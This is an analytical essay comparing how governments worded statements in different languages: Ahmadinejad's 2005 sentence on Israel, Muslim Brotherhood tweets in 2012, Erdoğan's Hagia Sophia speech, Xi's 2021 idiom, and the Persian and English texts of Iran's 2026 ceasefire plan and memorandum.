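The official English was harsher than the Persian, which is odd because a government usually has reason to sound milder abroad. Iran softened another slogan in English. Teitelbaum reproduces posters that read "Death to Israel" in Persian and "Down with Israel" in English. A translator at IRNA may simply have used the English phrase that had been used for Khomeini's words for years.

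### From a news release to a vote in Congress

On the day of the speech, Mail & Guardian's *‘Israel must be wiped off the map’* (2005) attributed the phrase to Iran's state-run media. By the next day, the word "regime" was also missing from the quotation. RFE/RL's *Iran* (2005) has Ahmadinejad declaring that "Israel must be wiped off the map". Britain, France and Spain said they would summon Iranian envoys to explain.

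Some institutions were careful at first to describe the remarks as reported. The UN's *Security Council Press Statement on Iran* (2005) condemned remarks "attributed to" Ahmadinejad. Three weeks after the speech, a speaker in the European Parliament (2005) said that Ahmadinejad was "reported to have called" for Israel to be wiped from the map. American officials soon dropped such qualifications. In March 2006, President George W. Bush spoke of Iran's "stated objective" to destroy Israel. R. Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, cited the "stated wish to wipe Israel off the map" as a reason the United States could not live with a nuclear-armed Iran.

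In 2007 the US House of Representatives voted 411 to 2 to ask the Security Council to charge Ahmadinejad with violating the Genocide Convention. Dennis Kucinich, one of the two who voted against, asked for alternative translations to go into the record. By then the wording had practical consequences, but probably few of the 411 thought their vote depended on one noun, because Ahmadinejad had said much more about Israel since 2005.

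Norouzi accuses the press of deliberately making Ahmadinejad's later words harsher too. In December 2006 the Associated Press (AP), citing IRNA, quoted him as saying that the Zionist regime would be "wiped out" as the Soviet Union had been. IRNA's English report said the regime would "vanish" as the Soviet Union "disappeared". Norouzi calls this irrefutable proof of manipulation, but IRNA also publishes in Persian, and the AP's reporter may have translated that text himself. Norouzi would need to compare both English versions with the Persian before accusing the press of manipulation.

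Corrections were slow and limited. The Mossadegh Project's *Caught Red-Handed* quotes a 2007 BBC text that says Ahmadinejad envisaged a Palestinian state replacing Israel, and that translators widely rendered his statement as a call for Israel to be "wiped off the map". In 2011 Glenn Kessler, The Washington Post's fact-checker, gave a Pinocchio, his mark for a misleading claim, to people who repeated the phrase without context (quoted in New Statesman, 2012). The next year Dan Meridor, Israel's deputy prime minister, conceded to Al Jazeera that Ahmadinejad had not used the words, according to Democracy Now!'s *Israeli Minister Admits Ahmadinejad Never Said Israel Should Be Wiped Off*. About two decades after the speech, The New York Times still described him by his calls to "wipe Israel off the map" (quoted in Property and Freedom Society's *Iran Never Threatened to ‘Wipe Israel Off the Map’*).

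### Does "regime" mean the government or the country?

Cole's stronger argument was about the noun "regime". He held that Ahmadinejad wanted a regime to end, which would change how people are governed, not whether they exist. He pointed out that Ariel Sharon, then Israel's prime minister, had ended the occupation regime in Gaza by withdrawing from it in 2005.

The rest of the speech makes the comparison with Gaza very hard to accept. In Fathi's translation, Ahmadinejad calls the withdrawal a trick, meant to get Muslim countries to recognise Israel and to end the matter with a Palestinian government alongside it. He says that foreign powers have been trying to legitimise the occupying regime for more than 50 years. Hitchens noticed that this cannot refer to the territories Israel captured in 1967, only 38 years before the speech. Ahmadinejad also says that nobody may allow "this historical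 enemy" to exist in the heart of the Islamic world. He was plainly talking about the state of Israel, whichever party governed it. Opinio Juris' *Ahmadinejad's calls for eliminating Israel* (2006) reaches the same conclusion and adds, correctly, that it holds under either translation.

But ending a state need not mean killing its people. Teitelbaum argues that it is hard to wipe a country off the map without destroying its population, but his argument relies on an English idiom that he himself calls non-literal. Ahmadinejad's own example was the Soviet Union, which dissolved in 1991 while its people remained. *Ahmadinejad once again fails to call for the annihilation of Israel* (Cole, 2010) describes him as supporting an "admittedly odd" single state in which Palestinians and "at least some Jews" would vote.

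Much depends on how many Jews that would be, and Ahmadinejad gave different answers. In the 2005 speech he said that people who had come from far away to plunder the land had no right to choose for the Palestinian nation. In December 2006 he proposed elections among Jews, Christians and Muslims. In February 2008 he told the French newspaper Le Monde that Israelis were an invented people who "must leave the territory", which would mean mass expulsion. Since he said this to a Western newspaper, the differences do not fit the familiar pattern of a harsh message at home and a mild one abroad.

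Teitelbaum also tries to settle the meaning by asking how Iranians understood the sentence. He writes that Persian-language bloggers took it, "without exception", to mean Israel's physical destruction. He puts the number of Persian blogs at close to 180,000 and quotes from five blogs and forums, but he doesn't say how he found them or how many he checked. The quotes show that some Iranians, including critics of Ahmadinejad, read him this way, but not that all Persian-language bloggers did.

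### Was it a threat?

Close translation can establish that the sentence does not include the word "map", that its subject is a regime, and that it does not specify who would do the erasing. Together with the rest of the speech, it can establish that Ahmadinejad wanted Israel to cease to exist as a state. Translation cannot show whether Iran meant to attack. Bronner likened this to the difference between "I wish you were dead" and "I am going to kill you". He concluded that Ahmadinejad did seem to have called for Israel to be wiped off the map, but that whether this amounted to a call for war remained open.

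People on both sides have drawn further conclusions from the wording. Jonathan Steele, a Guardian columnist, thought "page of time" suggested that Ahmadinejad did not expect Israel to disappear soon. But in the Persian text that Teitelbaum prints, Ahmadinejad said in the same speech that the "stain of disgrace" would *soon* be cleaned from the Islamic world. Norouzi thinks the three fallen governments mentioned in the speech suggest that Ahmadinejad meant regime change, not war. The Shah of Iran fell to a revolution and the Soviet Union collapsed from within, but Saddam Hussein fell to an American invasion.

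Ahmadinejad said that a "new wave" that had started in Palestine would remove the stain. The Mail & Guardian's report interprets this as a wave of attacks, and Bronner notes that Iran had long supported Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, both of which had killed many Israelis. The most defensible reading is therefore that Ahmadinejad was endorsing violence by groups his government backed, without announcing an attack by Iran itself. Cole's reading understates this endorsement of violence, and Bush's phrase "specific threat" goes too far because Ahmadinejad did not announce an Iranian attack.

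Judging whether Iran would attack Israel requires evidence beyond the translation. Michael Axworthy, a former head of the Iran section at Britain's Foreign Office, thought the meaning was "pretty clear" when the slogan appeared draped over missiles in military parades. Teitelbaum has a photograph of this from September 2003, two years before the speech. The display is better evidence than the translation of any verb, because the state chose to put the words on a weapon that could reach Israel. It still shows only that the state was sending a message, not that it had ordered an attack.

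A speaker's authority matters too, as it did for the wartime analysts who ranked speakers before comparing them. In Iran the supreme leader, not the president, has the final say on war. Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, said in June 2006, "We will never start a war." Teitelbaum reports that Khamenei had begun trying to limit the damage in 2005 by insisting that Iran did not seek Israel's military destruction. He also points out that Khamenei had called Israel a "cancerous tumor" in 2000 and had appointed Shariatmadari, who wrote the Kayhan editorial about the political map. Khamenei addressed his assurance to the world while Iran was under pressure over its nuclear programme, so, like Ahmadinejad's speech, it is not direct evidence of the speaker's intentions.

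The wording mattered to Cole because he opposed a pre-emptive war on Iran. He told Bronner that he knew Ahmadinejad was hostile to Israel, that the real question was whether this justified such a war, and that "the boring philology is part of the reason for the no". It could only be a small part, because the case for war depended much more on whether Iran was preparing an attack than on how Ahmadinejad's sentence was translated.

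### What Iranian officials did with the phrase

Iranian officials were inconsistent about the translation, though they could have issued a corrected one and kept to it if they thought the world had misquoted their president. Bronner found that the president's English website used "wipe away" and "wipe off" in 2006. He also said that the foreign minister did not dispute the translation when reporters in Brussels asked about the phrase. The minister instead replied that nobody can wipe a country off the map and that Iran simply opposed this particular state. The Japan Times' *Threats against Iran feed off modern myths* (2009) cites the minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, as denying the charge, but he may have been denying the intention rather than the translation. In June 2006, a press officer at Iran's UN mission complained in a letter to The Washington Post about the president's "misinterpreted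 remarks".

Ahmadinejad had the best opportunity to clear the matter up. In September 2006 Lally Weymouth of The Washington Post asked him four times whether he wanted Israel wiped off the face of the Earth. He talked about 60 years of war, proposed a referendum for the Palestinians, and finally asked whether this was a test. He never said yes or told her the quotation was wrong. Hitchens took his failure to deny it as a sign that the translation was fair. But a politician may have other reasons to leave a misquotation uncorrected, especially when correcting it would sound at home like a retreat from Khomeini.

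The official English also changed. IRNA used the word "vanish" about the regime in December 2006. In July 2012, according to The Forward's *Ahmadinejad Says Goal is Israel’s ‘Annihilation’*, it reported Ahmadinejad calling for "the annihilation of the Zionist regime". Between those dates, banners in English read "Israel should be wiped out of the face of the world", including one on a building of the Basij, a state militia.

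In March 2016, more than two years after Ahmadinejad left office, the semi-official Fars agency reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had tested a missile bearing a similar message in Hebrew. Jacobson (2017), in *Benjamin Netanyahu largely correct on Iranian missiles with Hebrew-language threats*, found no reason to doubt the report. Greg Thielmann, a former American official, told him that the Guards might have added the slogan without approval from Tehran. The Hebrew translation was incomplete, ending at "Israel must be wiped out from".

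## Official accounts and translations that differ by language: Egypt, Turkey and China

Many people translated Ahmadinejad's sentence, so each side could blame someone else's English. In the Egyptian, Turkish and Chinese cases, the speaker's own side published the text in both languages, so a hostile translator can't explain the differences. But the differences aren't necessarily all deliberate. A movement may employ separate staff for each language, an editor with room for six sentences has to cut the rest of a speech, and a translator may replace an idiom that would sound grotesque abroad. The published texts give some evidence for and against each explanation.

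### The Muslim Brotherhood and the US embassy in Cairo

On 11 September 2012, hundreds of Egyptians angry about an American-made film that insulted the Prophet Muhammad climbed the wall of the US embassy in Cairo. They pulled down the American flag and put up a black Islamist banner. Egypt's new president, Mohammed Morsi, came from the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, but the Brotherhood had not called the protest, according to an Associated Press story on TheBlaze.

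Within two days the Brotherhood's English Twitter account, Ikhwanweb, passed on a message from the group's deputy leader, Khairat el-Shater, saying he was relieved that none of the embassy's staff had been harmed and hoped relations between the two countries would survive. The embassy publicly thanked him, then added, "By the way, have you checked out your own Arabic feeds?" and said it read those too. A few minutes later Ikhwanweb replied that it understood the embassy was under a lot of stress, but it would help to "point out exactly the Arabic feed of concern". The embassy did not answer straight away, and Collier indicates in the Daily Dot that it later deleted its tweet.

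Egypt Independent's *US Embassy, Muslim Brotherhood spat on Twitter over embassy protests* supplied the detail that Ikhwanweb had asked for. The news site checked the Arabic accounts of the Brotherhood and its political arm, the Freedom and Justice Party. The Brotherhood's account had linked to an article on its website headlined "Egyptians revolt to defend the prophet in front of the American embassy". The article described young people entering the embassy and burning the flag, and did not condemn them. The English website seemed to have no similar article. Both Arabic accounts had condemned violent protests in general terms, but neither had expressed concern for the embassy's staff.

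The headline's tone depends partly on the translation. Ahram Online's *We can read Arabic too* says Egyptians "rise to defend the Prophet", while Bloomberg Businessweek, as quoted in Tucson Weekly's *US's Cairo Embassy Notices Muslim Brotherhood's English And Arabic Feeds Say Two* (2012), says they revolt "for the Prophet's victory". The Arabic word was probably *nusra*, which means support but shares a root with the word for victory. Bloomberg's version makes the Brotherhood sound as if it were celebrating a win over the Americans. Translated as "defend" or "support", the headline sounds like approval of a protest, which is still very different from Shater's message.

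The article also wasn't typical of what the Brotherhood was publishing in Arabic. Mic's *US Embassy Breach in Cairo Sparks An Amusing Twitter War* reports that most of the tweets on the subject from the Brotherhood's website only condemned the film and demanded the prosecution of its director. The Associated Press also found that the Brotherhood had issued statements in both Arabic and English calling the breach of the embassy grounds unacceptable. The official statements in the two languages therefore agreed on the most important question, whether the protesters had been right to break in.

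The English and Arabic output therefore differed mainly in what they left out. The English output omitted the article about the burning flag, and the Arabic output omitted the sympathy. The sympathy and the article don't contradict each other, since a person can support a protest and be glad that nobody was hurt. Two of the Arabic texts came closer to a contradiction, as one called the breach unacceptable and the other described it with apparent approval.

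The absence of Shater's sympathy message in Arabic is weaker evidence of double-dealing than the absence of the article from the English site. Shater was addressing Americans, so it was normal to write in English. Judging whether he was hiding the message from Egyptians would require knowing how often his other English messages also appeared in Arabic. A harmless reason for leaving the article off the English site is harder to find, because foreign readers were following the attack closely and an English editor could easily see that they would react badly to it.

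Separate staff could explain the difference, and there is unusually good evidence that nobody was coordinating these accounts closely. Around the same time, someone running the Freedom and Justice Party's Arabic account criticised the embassy protest on that account and likened it to an anti-Brotherhood demonstration in August. The party later explained on Facebook that the operator had meant to post the remark from a personal account. If one employee could post a private opinion on an official feed by accident, another could probably link to a sensational article without asking Shater. Ikhwanweb may even have been sincere in asking which feed the embassy meant, though the question was also a good way to press the embassy for an answer.

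The embassy had the same problem that week. Before the attack, it had issued a statement deploring attempts to hurt the religious feelings of Muslims. President Barack Obama later disavowed the statement. According to Mic, a single staff member had written it and ignored explicit instructions not to release it. Few people would call US policy two-faced because of that statement, and the Brotherhood deserved some of the same allowance.

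According to Mic, the Brotherhood already had a reputation for issuing different statements in English and Arabic, most famously after the death of Osama bin Laden in May 2011. Its leaders had therefore had more than a year to get the two teams to read each other's work. They may not have ordered the difference, but they had reason to expect one and little incentive to prevent it. The analyst Shadi Hamid thought it was ordinary politics, because elected leaders "play to their conservative base".

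### Erdoğan's speech on Hagia Sophia

Hagia Sophia in Istanbul opened as a cathedral in 537, became a mosque after the Ottoman conquest in 1453 and a museum in the 1930s. On 10 July 2020 a Turkish court annulled the decree that had made it a museum. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan signed a new decree turning it back into a mosque and explained the decision that evening in a half-hour speech in Turkish.

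Two graphics with excerpts from the speech then appeared on Twitter. The English one, from the presidency's account, said the doors would be open to all, "foreign or local, Muslim or non-Muslim". It described the building as the shared heritage of humanity and asserted Turkey's sovereign right to decide how to use it. The Arabic one, from Erdoğan's personal Arabic account, linked the revival of Hagia Sophia to the freedom of the al-Aqsa mosque, which is in a part of Jerusalem that Israel captured in 1967. It included greetings to the cities of Muslim heritage "from Bukhara to Andalusia".

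The journalist Jenan Moussa posted the two graphics together with the words "Spot the difference." Al Arabiya English's *Turkey's Hagia Sophia mosque move sparks controversy, Erdogan accused of double speak* (2020) collected similar reactions, including one from a commentator at the London School of Economics who saw "Two Completely Contradictory Messages". The contrast between the graphics was real, although Al Arabiya is Saudi-owned and Saudi Arabia was a regional rival of Turkey.

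The New Arab's *Hagia Sophia resurrection paves way for 'Al-Aqsa liberation', Erdogan says* (2020) made a more serious claim, that the sentence about al-Aqsa was missing from the presidency's English website. This seems to be wrong. Misbar's fact-check *Erdogan's Statement in English is the Same* (2020) found the full English statement on that website, including the reference to al-Aqsa. So did *Following Hagia Sophia's Reversion To Mosque, Turkish Office Of The Presidency Tweets* (2020) from MEMRI, which had no interest in defending Erdoğan. The presidency could have added the sentence later, since The New Arab's report came out the day after the speech and the other two a few days after that, but neither of them mentions such a change.

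The English account of the speech from Erdoğan's party, AK Party's *President Erdoğan* (2020), prints the sentence in capital letters as a heading, so the party was not hiding it either. Other official English pages leave it out. The summary in Turkey's Directorate of Communications' *President Erdoğan* covers the entrance fee and the opening date but not Jerusalem. The longer summary from the state religious authority, Diyanet's *President Erdoğan signs the decree on re-opening of Hagia Sophia for worship* (2020), covers Islamophobia and the history of the building's endowment but not al-Aqsa.

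| Text | Language | Promises that the building will be open to all | Mentions al-Aqsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdoğan's speech | Turkish | Yes | Yes |
| Graphic from the presidency | English | Yes | No |
| Graphic from Erdoğan's Arabic account | Arabic | No | Yes |
| AK Party's account | English | Yes | Yes |
| Directorate of Communications' summary | English | Yes | No |
| Diyanet's summary | English | Yes | No |

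Where the sentence did appear in English, its wording was not softened. It says that the resurrection of Hagia Sophia "heralds the liberation of the al-Aqsa Mosque". The pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak, as quoted in English by JNS, gives the Turkish as "the harbinger of the liberation". Al Arabiya English translates the Arabic as a sign toward "the return of freedom" to the mosque, and MEMRI as "liberation". If Al Arabiya's translation is closer, the official English is slightly more warlike than the Arabic. The Jerusalem Post's *Turkey vows to 'liberate Al-Aqsa' after turning Hagia Sophia to mosque* suggests that Ankara varied the translations to hide part of its views, although it quotes the al-Aqsa sentence in English from the presidency's website.

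One phrase did lose a connotation in English, most likely because it is hard to translate. The official English version goes on to say that Muslims want to come out of "the interregnum", which probably puzzled most readers. MEMRI explains that the Turkish phrase, *fetret devri*, usually refers to the Ottoman civil war of 1402 to 1413. Some religious groups also use it for the period since Turkey abolished the caliphate in 1924, and others use it loosely for infighting among Muslims. Some Turks may therefore have heard a hint about the caliphate. "Interregnum" is a correct translation, and a translator could hardly have conveyed the hint without a footnote. The Arabic graphic uses "periods of darkness", which also loses the hint.

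The full English text was thus close to the speech, and the omission was in the graphics and summaries. Some omission was unavoidable, because a half-hour speech runs to perhaps 3,000 words and a graphic has room for about 150, or 5%. If two editors each picked their 5% at random, their graphics would have only about 5% of their content in common, or seven or eight words. Critics could therefore have made a "spot the difference" picture out of almost any long speech.

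The editors clearly chose the excerpts with their readers in mind, since the English graphic is all about reassurance and sovereignty and the Arabic one is all about Muslim solidarity. Misbar rightly considers this normal for politicians. Even so, most people who saw the English graphic probably never opened the presidency's website, and they would have been surprised to learn that the same speech had looked forward to the liberation of al-Aqsa. The omission misled casual readers, although the two messages don't contradict each other, because Turkey's president can want al-Aqsa liberated and still let tourists into a mosque in Istanbul.

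The difference between the graphics may be due as much to the choice of account as to the choice of language. The English graphic came from a government office and the Arabic one from Erdoğan's personal account, and the office's Turkish account also posted the sentence about the shared heritage of humanity. Perhaps the office wanted to sound statesmanlike in every language, while the people running Erdoğan's own accounts wanted to excite his admirers. Comparing what his personal Turkish, English and Arabic accounts quoted that day would be a fairer test than comparing the two graphics. His Arabic account soon posted the drier message too, saying on 15 July that the real issue was sovereignty over the building and the city.

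Erdoğan answered his foreign critics by insisting on that sovereignty. Neither he nor his office seems to have responded to the charge about the graphics.

Erdoğan gave the religious message to Turks as well as Arabs. *Mağlubiyet, Mağduriyet ve Güç Gösterileri Arasında AKP'nin Ayasofya Kararı* (Ünal, 2025) analysed 20 speeches since 2014 in which he mentioned Hagia Sophia. In Turkish, too, he presented the conversion as good news for the Islamic world and as an answer to attacks on Islamic symbols. The Turkish public therefore heard both messages, while each foreign audience got only one.

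Ünal also describes a much clearer reversal, made entirely in Turkish. At a rally before the local elections of March 2019, a member of the public asked Erdoğan to make Hagia Sophia a mosque again. He refused, saying that this would harm Turkey far more than it would help. About a week later he said that it could easily happen. Ünal attributes the eventual conversion to Erdoğan's need for a victory after his party lost Istanbul and other large cities in those elections. Comparing only the Turkish, Arabic and English versions of the 2020 speech would not have revealed this reversal.

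### Xi Jinping's wall of steel

On 1 July 2021 the Chinese leader Xi Jinping marked the Communist Party's hundredth anniversary with a speech to some 70,000 people in Tiananmen Square in Beijing. He said China had never bullied, oppressed or enslaved anyone and would not let foreign forces do so to China. English versions differ on what he said would happen to anyone who tried. In South China Morning Post's *Communist Party centenary*, such people "will have their heads cracked and bleeding" against a great wall of steel. A news report in Egypt Independent has "heads bashed bloody". In the official English version, which came out hours later, they will only find themselves "on a collision course" with the wall.

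That phrase got all the attention, but it was one of several changes in the same two sentences. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, published an adapted version of a letter to The Washington Post that includes the Chinese text and a careful translation.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| *nuyi* | enslave | "subjugate" |
| *wangxiang* | vainly hope to | "would attempt to" |
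| *yong xuerou zhucheng* | built with flesh and blood | "forged" |
| *peng de tou po xue liu* | collide until the head breaks and blood flows | "on a collision course" |

Defenders of the official version argue that the last phrase is a dead idiom, which speakers use without picturing any blood. China Focus' *Bridging the Gap, One Word at a Time* calls the official English "fair and balanced" and says that it conveys China's determination. English has similar idioms, such as saying that a company "got slaughtered" in the market, and a Chinese translation that made this sound like a massacre would be a bad one.

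But a conventional idiom can still be violent. The equivalents listed in Language Log's *Yet another literary misreading by Xi Jinping* range from the fairly harmless "knock one's head against a brick wall" to "beaten to a pulp". The China Project's *Editor's note for Friday, July 2, 2021* (2021) says that the phrase describes a violent battering and utter defeat, and calls the official translation "anodyne". Sebastian Veg, a scholar of China in Paris, said in VICE that it was definitely an idiom and that people should not take it too literally, but also that it was "without doubt a stylistic flourish".

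Veg seems right, because of the words Xi used around the idiom. People often overlook the literal meaning of a familiar idiom, but they can notice it again when the speaker mentions the thing it came from. "You'll get your fingers burned" is usually a mild warning about money, but beside a furnace it also suggests real burns. Xi described a wall for the heads to hit and said that it was built of flesh and blood.

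Chinese audiences noticed the phrase too. Axios' *Xi's fiery centenary* (2021) reports that "heads bashed bloody" became a trending topic on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with more than 900 million views. That number may overstate public interest, since one person can account for many views. Also, 49 of the top 50 topics that day concerned the centenary, which suggests that the list did not simply reflect what users found interesting. Still, a phrase that nobody found vivid would have been an odd one to pick out of a long speech.

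Some foreign versions of the idiom are wrong about who does the hitting, a mistake that the dispute over the idiom tends to obscure. Language Log explains that Chinese speakers can use the idiom with *da*, "beat", if somebody else inflicts the injury, or with *peng*, "collide", if people bring it on themselves. Xi used *peng*. The Wilson Center letter therefore says that the attackers would "bloody their own heads" on the wall, and it criticises a Washington Post editorial for depicting China as out to bash foreigners' heads. The letter is right about the grammar, and right that the warning applied only to people who tried to bully, oppress or enslave China. It was still a threat, because the wall was made of 1.4 billion Chinese people, who would have to resist for the attackers to be bloodied.

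A translation such as "will end up battered and bloody against a great wall of steel" would have kept the violence without suggesting that China meant to strike first. Compared with that, the official English mainly softens the tone. It also makes a small omission. Who will get hurt is clear in the Chinese, but two things on a collision course may both be damaged, or one may swerve. The two versions don't contradict each other, as both warn the same people against the same actions.

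Separate staff explain the difference less convincingly here than in Cairo. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, the party supplied the English text to Xinhua, the state news agency, so someone with authority very probably approved "collision course". Chinese media then repeated the phrase widely.

A translator's judgment is a more likely explanation, at least for the idiom. A professional might reasonably have decided that cracked skulls would give English readers the wrong idea. That doesn't explain the omission of "flesh and blood", which is ordinary English. In Chinese the words recall the national anthem, in which the people build a new Great Wall with their own flesh and blood. They refer to Chinese sacrifice, not to injured foreigners, so there was no harsh idiom to soften. It seems more likely that they were dropped to avoid any mention of blood in the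 English, or to keep the sentences short.

One could find out which by checking how the translators handled the rest of the speech, which must contain dozens of colourful set phrases, most of them about harmless things such as hard work or national revival. If they flattened those as often as the violent ones, "collision course" was probably just their usual style. If they kept the harmless images and removed the bloody ones, they were protecting Xi's image abroad. The following year, the volunteers of the Great Translation Movement would accuse Beijing's foreign-language media of doing the same. Two people who read both languages could check the speech in an afternoon or two, using the party's own texts.

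## Iran's 2026 ceasefire plan in Persian and English

Iran's ceasefire plan of April 2026 was harder to check than Xi's speech, whose English and Chinese texts were easy to match. Several texts of the plan were circulating at once, and outsiders could not tell which the United States had accepted as a basis for talks.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and the Gulf states, and its attacks and threats kept many commercial ships out of the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's traded oil in peacetime. On 7 April, after President Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight", Iran, the United States and Israel agreed to a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan helped broker. Trump said Iran had proposed a "workable" ten-point plan for ending the war.

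### A phrase missing from the English

The Associated Press soon noticed a difference and reported it in a one-line alert, *Iran includes ‘acceptance of enrichment’ in Farsi version of its ceasefire plan* (2026). (Farsi is another name for Persian.) A longer story, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire*, adds that the phrase was missing from English versions that Iranian diplomats shared with journalists. The English versions didn't contradict the Persian one, since a plan that doesn't mention enrichment doesn't rule it out.

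The phrase appears in a long statement by Iran's Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body. According to the translation in Middle East Eye's *Full text of Iran's National Security Council statement on ceasefire* (2026), the Council told Iranians that the enemy had suffered "an undeniable, historical, and crushing defeat". It then listed eight things the plan committed America to. The third, after non-aggression and Iranian control of the strait, was "the acceptance of enrichment".

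The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote a much shorter English statement for the same Council. Araghchi (2026), in *Statement on behalf of the Supreme National Security Council*, thanked Pakistan's leaders and said that Iran would stop fighting if the attacks on it stopped. He also promised two weeks of safe passage through the strait, in coordination with Iran's armed forces. He mentioned the ten-point proposal but none of its contents.

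Trump shared the foreign ministry's remarks and called the longer statement a fraud from a fake news site in Nigeria. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found no evidence for this and confirmed that Iranian state and semi-official media had published the statement. A CNN spokesperson, quoted by PolitiFact, said the network had received it from official Iranian spokespeople. The statement was therefore genuine, but its description of the plan may still have been inaccurate.

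### Why enrichment was the hardest issue

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment removes uranium-238, usually in centrifuges. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a country that enriches uranium for fuel also has most of what it needs to make bomb material.

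Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, which is closer to 90% than it sounds. If a fraction $x$ of the atoms are uranium-235, the number of unwanted atoms for each useful one is

$$\frac{1-x}{x}.$$

Natural uranium has about 140 uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom. That ratio falls to 0.67 at 60% enrichment and 0.11 at 90%. By the time a plant reaches 60%, it has removed more than 99% of the uranium-238 atoms it would have to remove for a weapon.

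Iran had insisted for years that its nuclear programme was peaceful. The American and Israeli governments had gone to war partly to eliminate it. After the ceasefire, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Trump's red lines, "namely the end of uranium enrichment in Iran", had not changed (Business Today, 2026). If Trump had accepted a plan containing the phrase, even as a starting point, he would have seemed to give up one of his main reasons for the war. But Iran's leaders would have had trouble telling their public that they had won if they dropped the demand.

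### Tailoring, several drafts or a careless release

An opinion writer in Ynet News thought the difference was deliberate. She argued that including the phrase in English would have ended the negotiations, while including it in Persian reassured Iranians that their government had not surrendered. Each side could later point to its own version. This motive is plausible and would explain why the phrase was left out of the English version.

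But other official Iranian sources published the same demand in English, so if Tehran was trying to keep it from English readers, it failed almost immediately. SHANA's *'Historic victory' over US, Iran says enemy forced to accept its proposal*, from the Iranian oil ministry's news service, lists "Acceptance of Iran's right to uranium enrichment". This goes further than the phrase the AP found, because accepting a right is a bigger concession than tolerating an activity. ANI's *Iran's Supreme National Security Council claims 'historic victory'* (2026), published early on the morning of 8 April, reports that Press TV, the state's English-language broadcaster, also included "enrichment rights".

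The writer's account of the negotiations is also doubtful. Iran sent its plan to the Americans through Pakistan, so American negotiators didn't depend on what diplomats gave reporters. The phrase was public in English within hours, and the two governments still signed a memorandum in June. Some diplomats may still have left the phrase out, but only to get gentler coverage of the plan.

American officials had a different explanation, that people were confusing several drafts. Vice President JD Vance said the Americans had immediately rejected a first ten-point proposal, which he thought ChatGPT had probably written, according to the Washington Examiner's *Vance attempts to clear up confusion around three Iran war peace proposals*. The proposal Trump had called workable was a later one. NDTV reports that Vance had learned from social media of another version, even more "maximalist" than the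 first. Leavitt likewise said that Trump's team had thrown out the first plan and accepted a modified one as a basis for talks.

Vance and Leavitt had an obvious interest in saying this, because it meant that Trump had never accepted enrichment. Trump weakened their account by calling the published plan fake on the same day that Vance described several Iranian texts. They could have confirmed their account by releasing the proposal Trump accepted.

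But the Council's own statement gives their account some support. After the list of American commitments, it describes the ten-point plan that Iran sent through Pakistan. The description covers passage through the strait, an end to the war against Iran's allies, the withdrawal of American forces, damages, sanctions, frozen assets and a binding UN resolution, but it doesn't mention enrichment. The Council introduced these points with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. Still, the phrase is missing from part of a statement written for Iranians, which is hard to explain as a difference between home and foreign audiences.

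The diplomats may have given reporters something close to the text that went to Washington, while the Council added enrichment when it told the public what Iran had won. The Persian version would then be the less accurate guide to the negotiations. Alternatively, the proposal may have included enrichment, and the diplomats left it out of the version they gave reporters. Only the copy Pakistan delivered, together with the exact English texts the AP saw, could settle this.

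Carelessness probably played some part in either case. The oil ministry's English included a demand that the diplomats' English left out, which suggests that nobody had told every office to use the same list. Iran was in the sixth week of a war that had killed its leader, so poor coordination would not be surprising. Poor coordination explains the inconsistent English better than it explains the Council's Persian, which a senior body presumably approved with some care. Most likely, officials wrote a victory announcement for Iranians and a separate text for negotiators and reporters, and made little effort to match the two.

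### The memorandum of June 2026

The negotiations went through more drafts. In early May, Iran sent a 14-point response to an American proposal, according to NPR's *Iran submits 14-point response to U.S. proposal to end war* (2026). On 14 June, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced an agreement. On the morning of 17 June, Press TV's *Bloomberg text of Iran-US MoU incomplete, contains inaccuracies* (2026) quoted an informed source who disputed another unofficial text, which had leaked to Bloomberg.

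Later that day Trump signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding at Versailles, and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran. Iran had insisted on a Persian text as well as an English one. "If the text were only in English, we might have encountered subjective translations," the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said in New Kerala's *Iran FM Spox* (2026). VOI's *The Iran-US Memorandum of Understanding signed by Pezeshkian-Trump* (2026) describes an official photograph of Pezeshkian holding the Persian text, with what appear to be both presidents' signatures at the bottom.

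Baghaei had reason to worry about translation. Foreigners had argued for years over how to translate Ahmadinejad's 2005 sentence about Israel into English, and the April plan had just caused a similar argument. A signed Persian text also helped the government at home, since Iranians could read what their president had agreed to without relying on an American translation.

In the memorandum, the two governments agreed only "to discuss the issue of enrichment", the central dispute, within a framework that a final deal would settle. The text includes neither Iran's April demand nor Trump's red line. Iran also reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, and both sides accepted diluting its enriched uranium on site, under international supervision, as the minimum way of dealing with the material.

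### Comparing the two texts

On the day of the signing, an American official read the English text to reporters, and Iran's state news agency, IRNA, published the Persian. Two early comparisons were unreliable. The Siasat Daily, an Indian newspaper, repeated a list of differences compiled by the Israeli channel i24NEWS, which said the American text promised only to "respect" Lebanon's sovereignty and did not mention Iran's "nuclear needs". Anadolu Agency's *US, Iranian versions of memorandum reveal shared roadmap to end war* (2026) treated several details as Iranian additions, including 60 days of free passage through the strait, talks with Oman and the dilution of uranium on site.

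The transcript in Axios' *READ* contains all of these supposed additions. It also has "ensuring" where i24NEWS had "respect", so both comparisons probably used an earlier or shortened American text. The difference between the two verbs matters most for Lebanon, because a country can respect its neighbour's sovereignty by staying out, but ensuring it might mean making others stay out too.

Replacing the unreliable American wording with the transcript leaves these differences:

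| Subject | English, as the US official read it | IRNA's Persian, in i24NEWS's English |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon's sovereignty and territorial integrity | "ensuring" | "guarantee" |
| Ship traffic while the US lifts its blockade | In proportion to pre-war traffic "being restored by" Iran | In proportion to pre-war traffic "as determined by" Iran |
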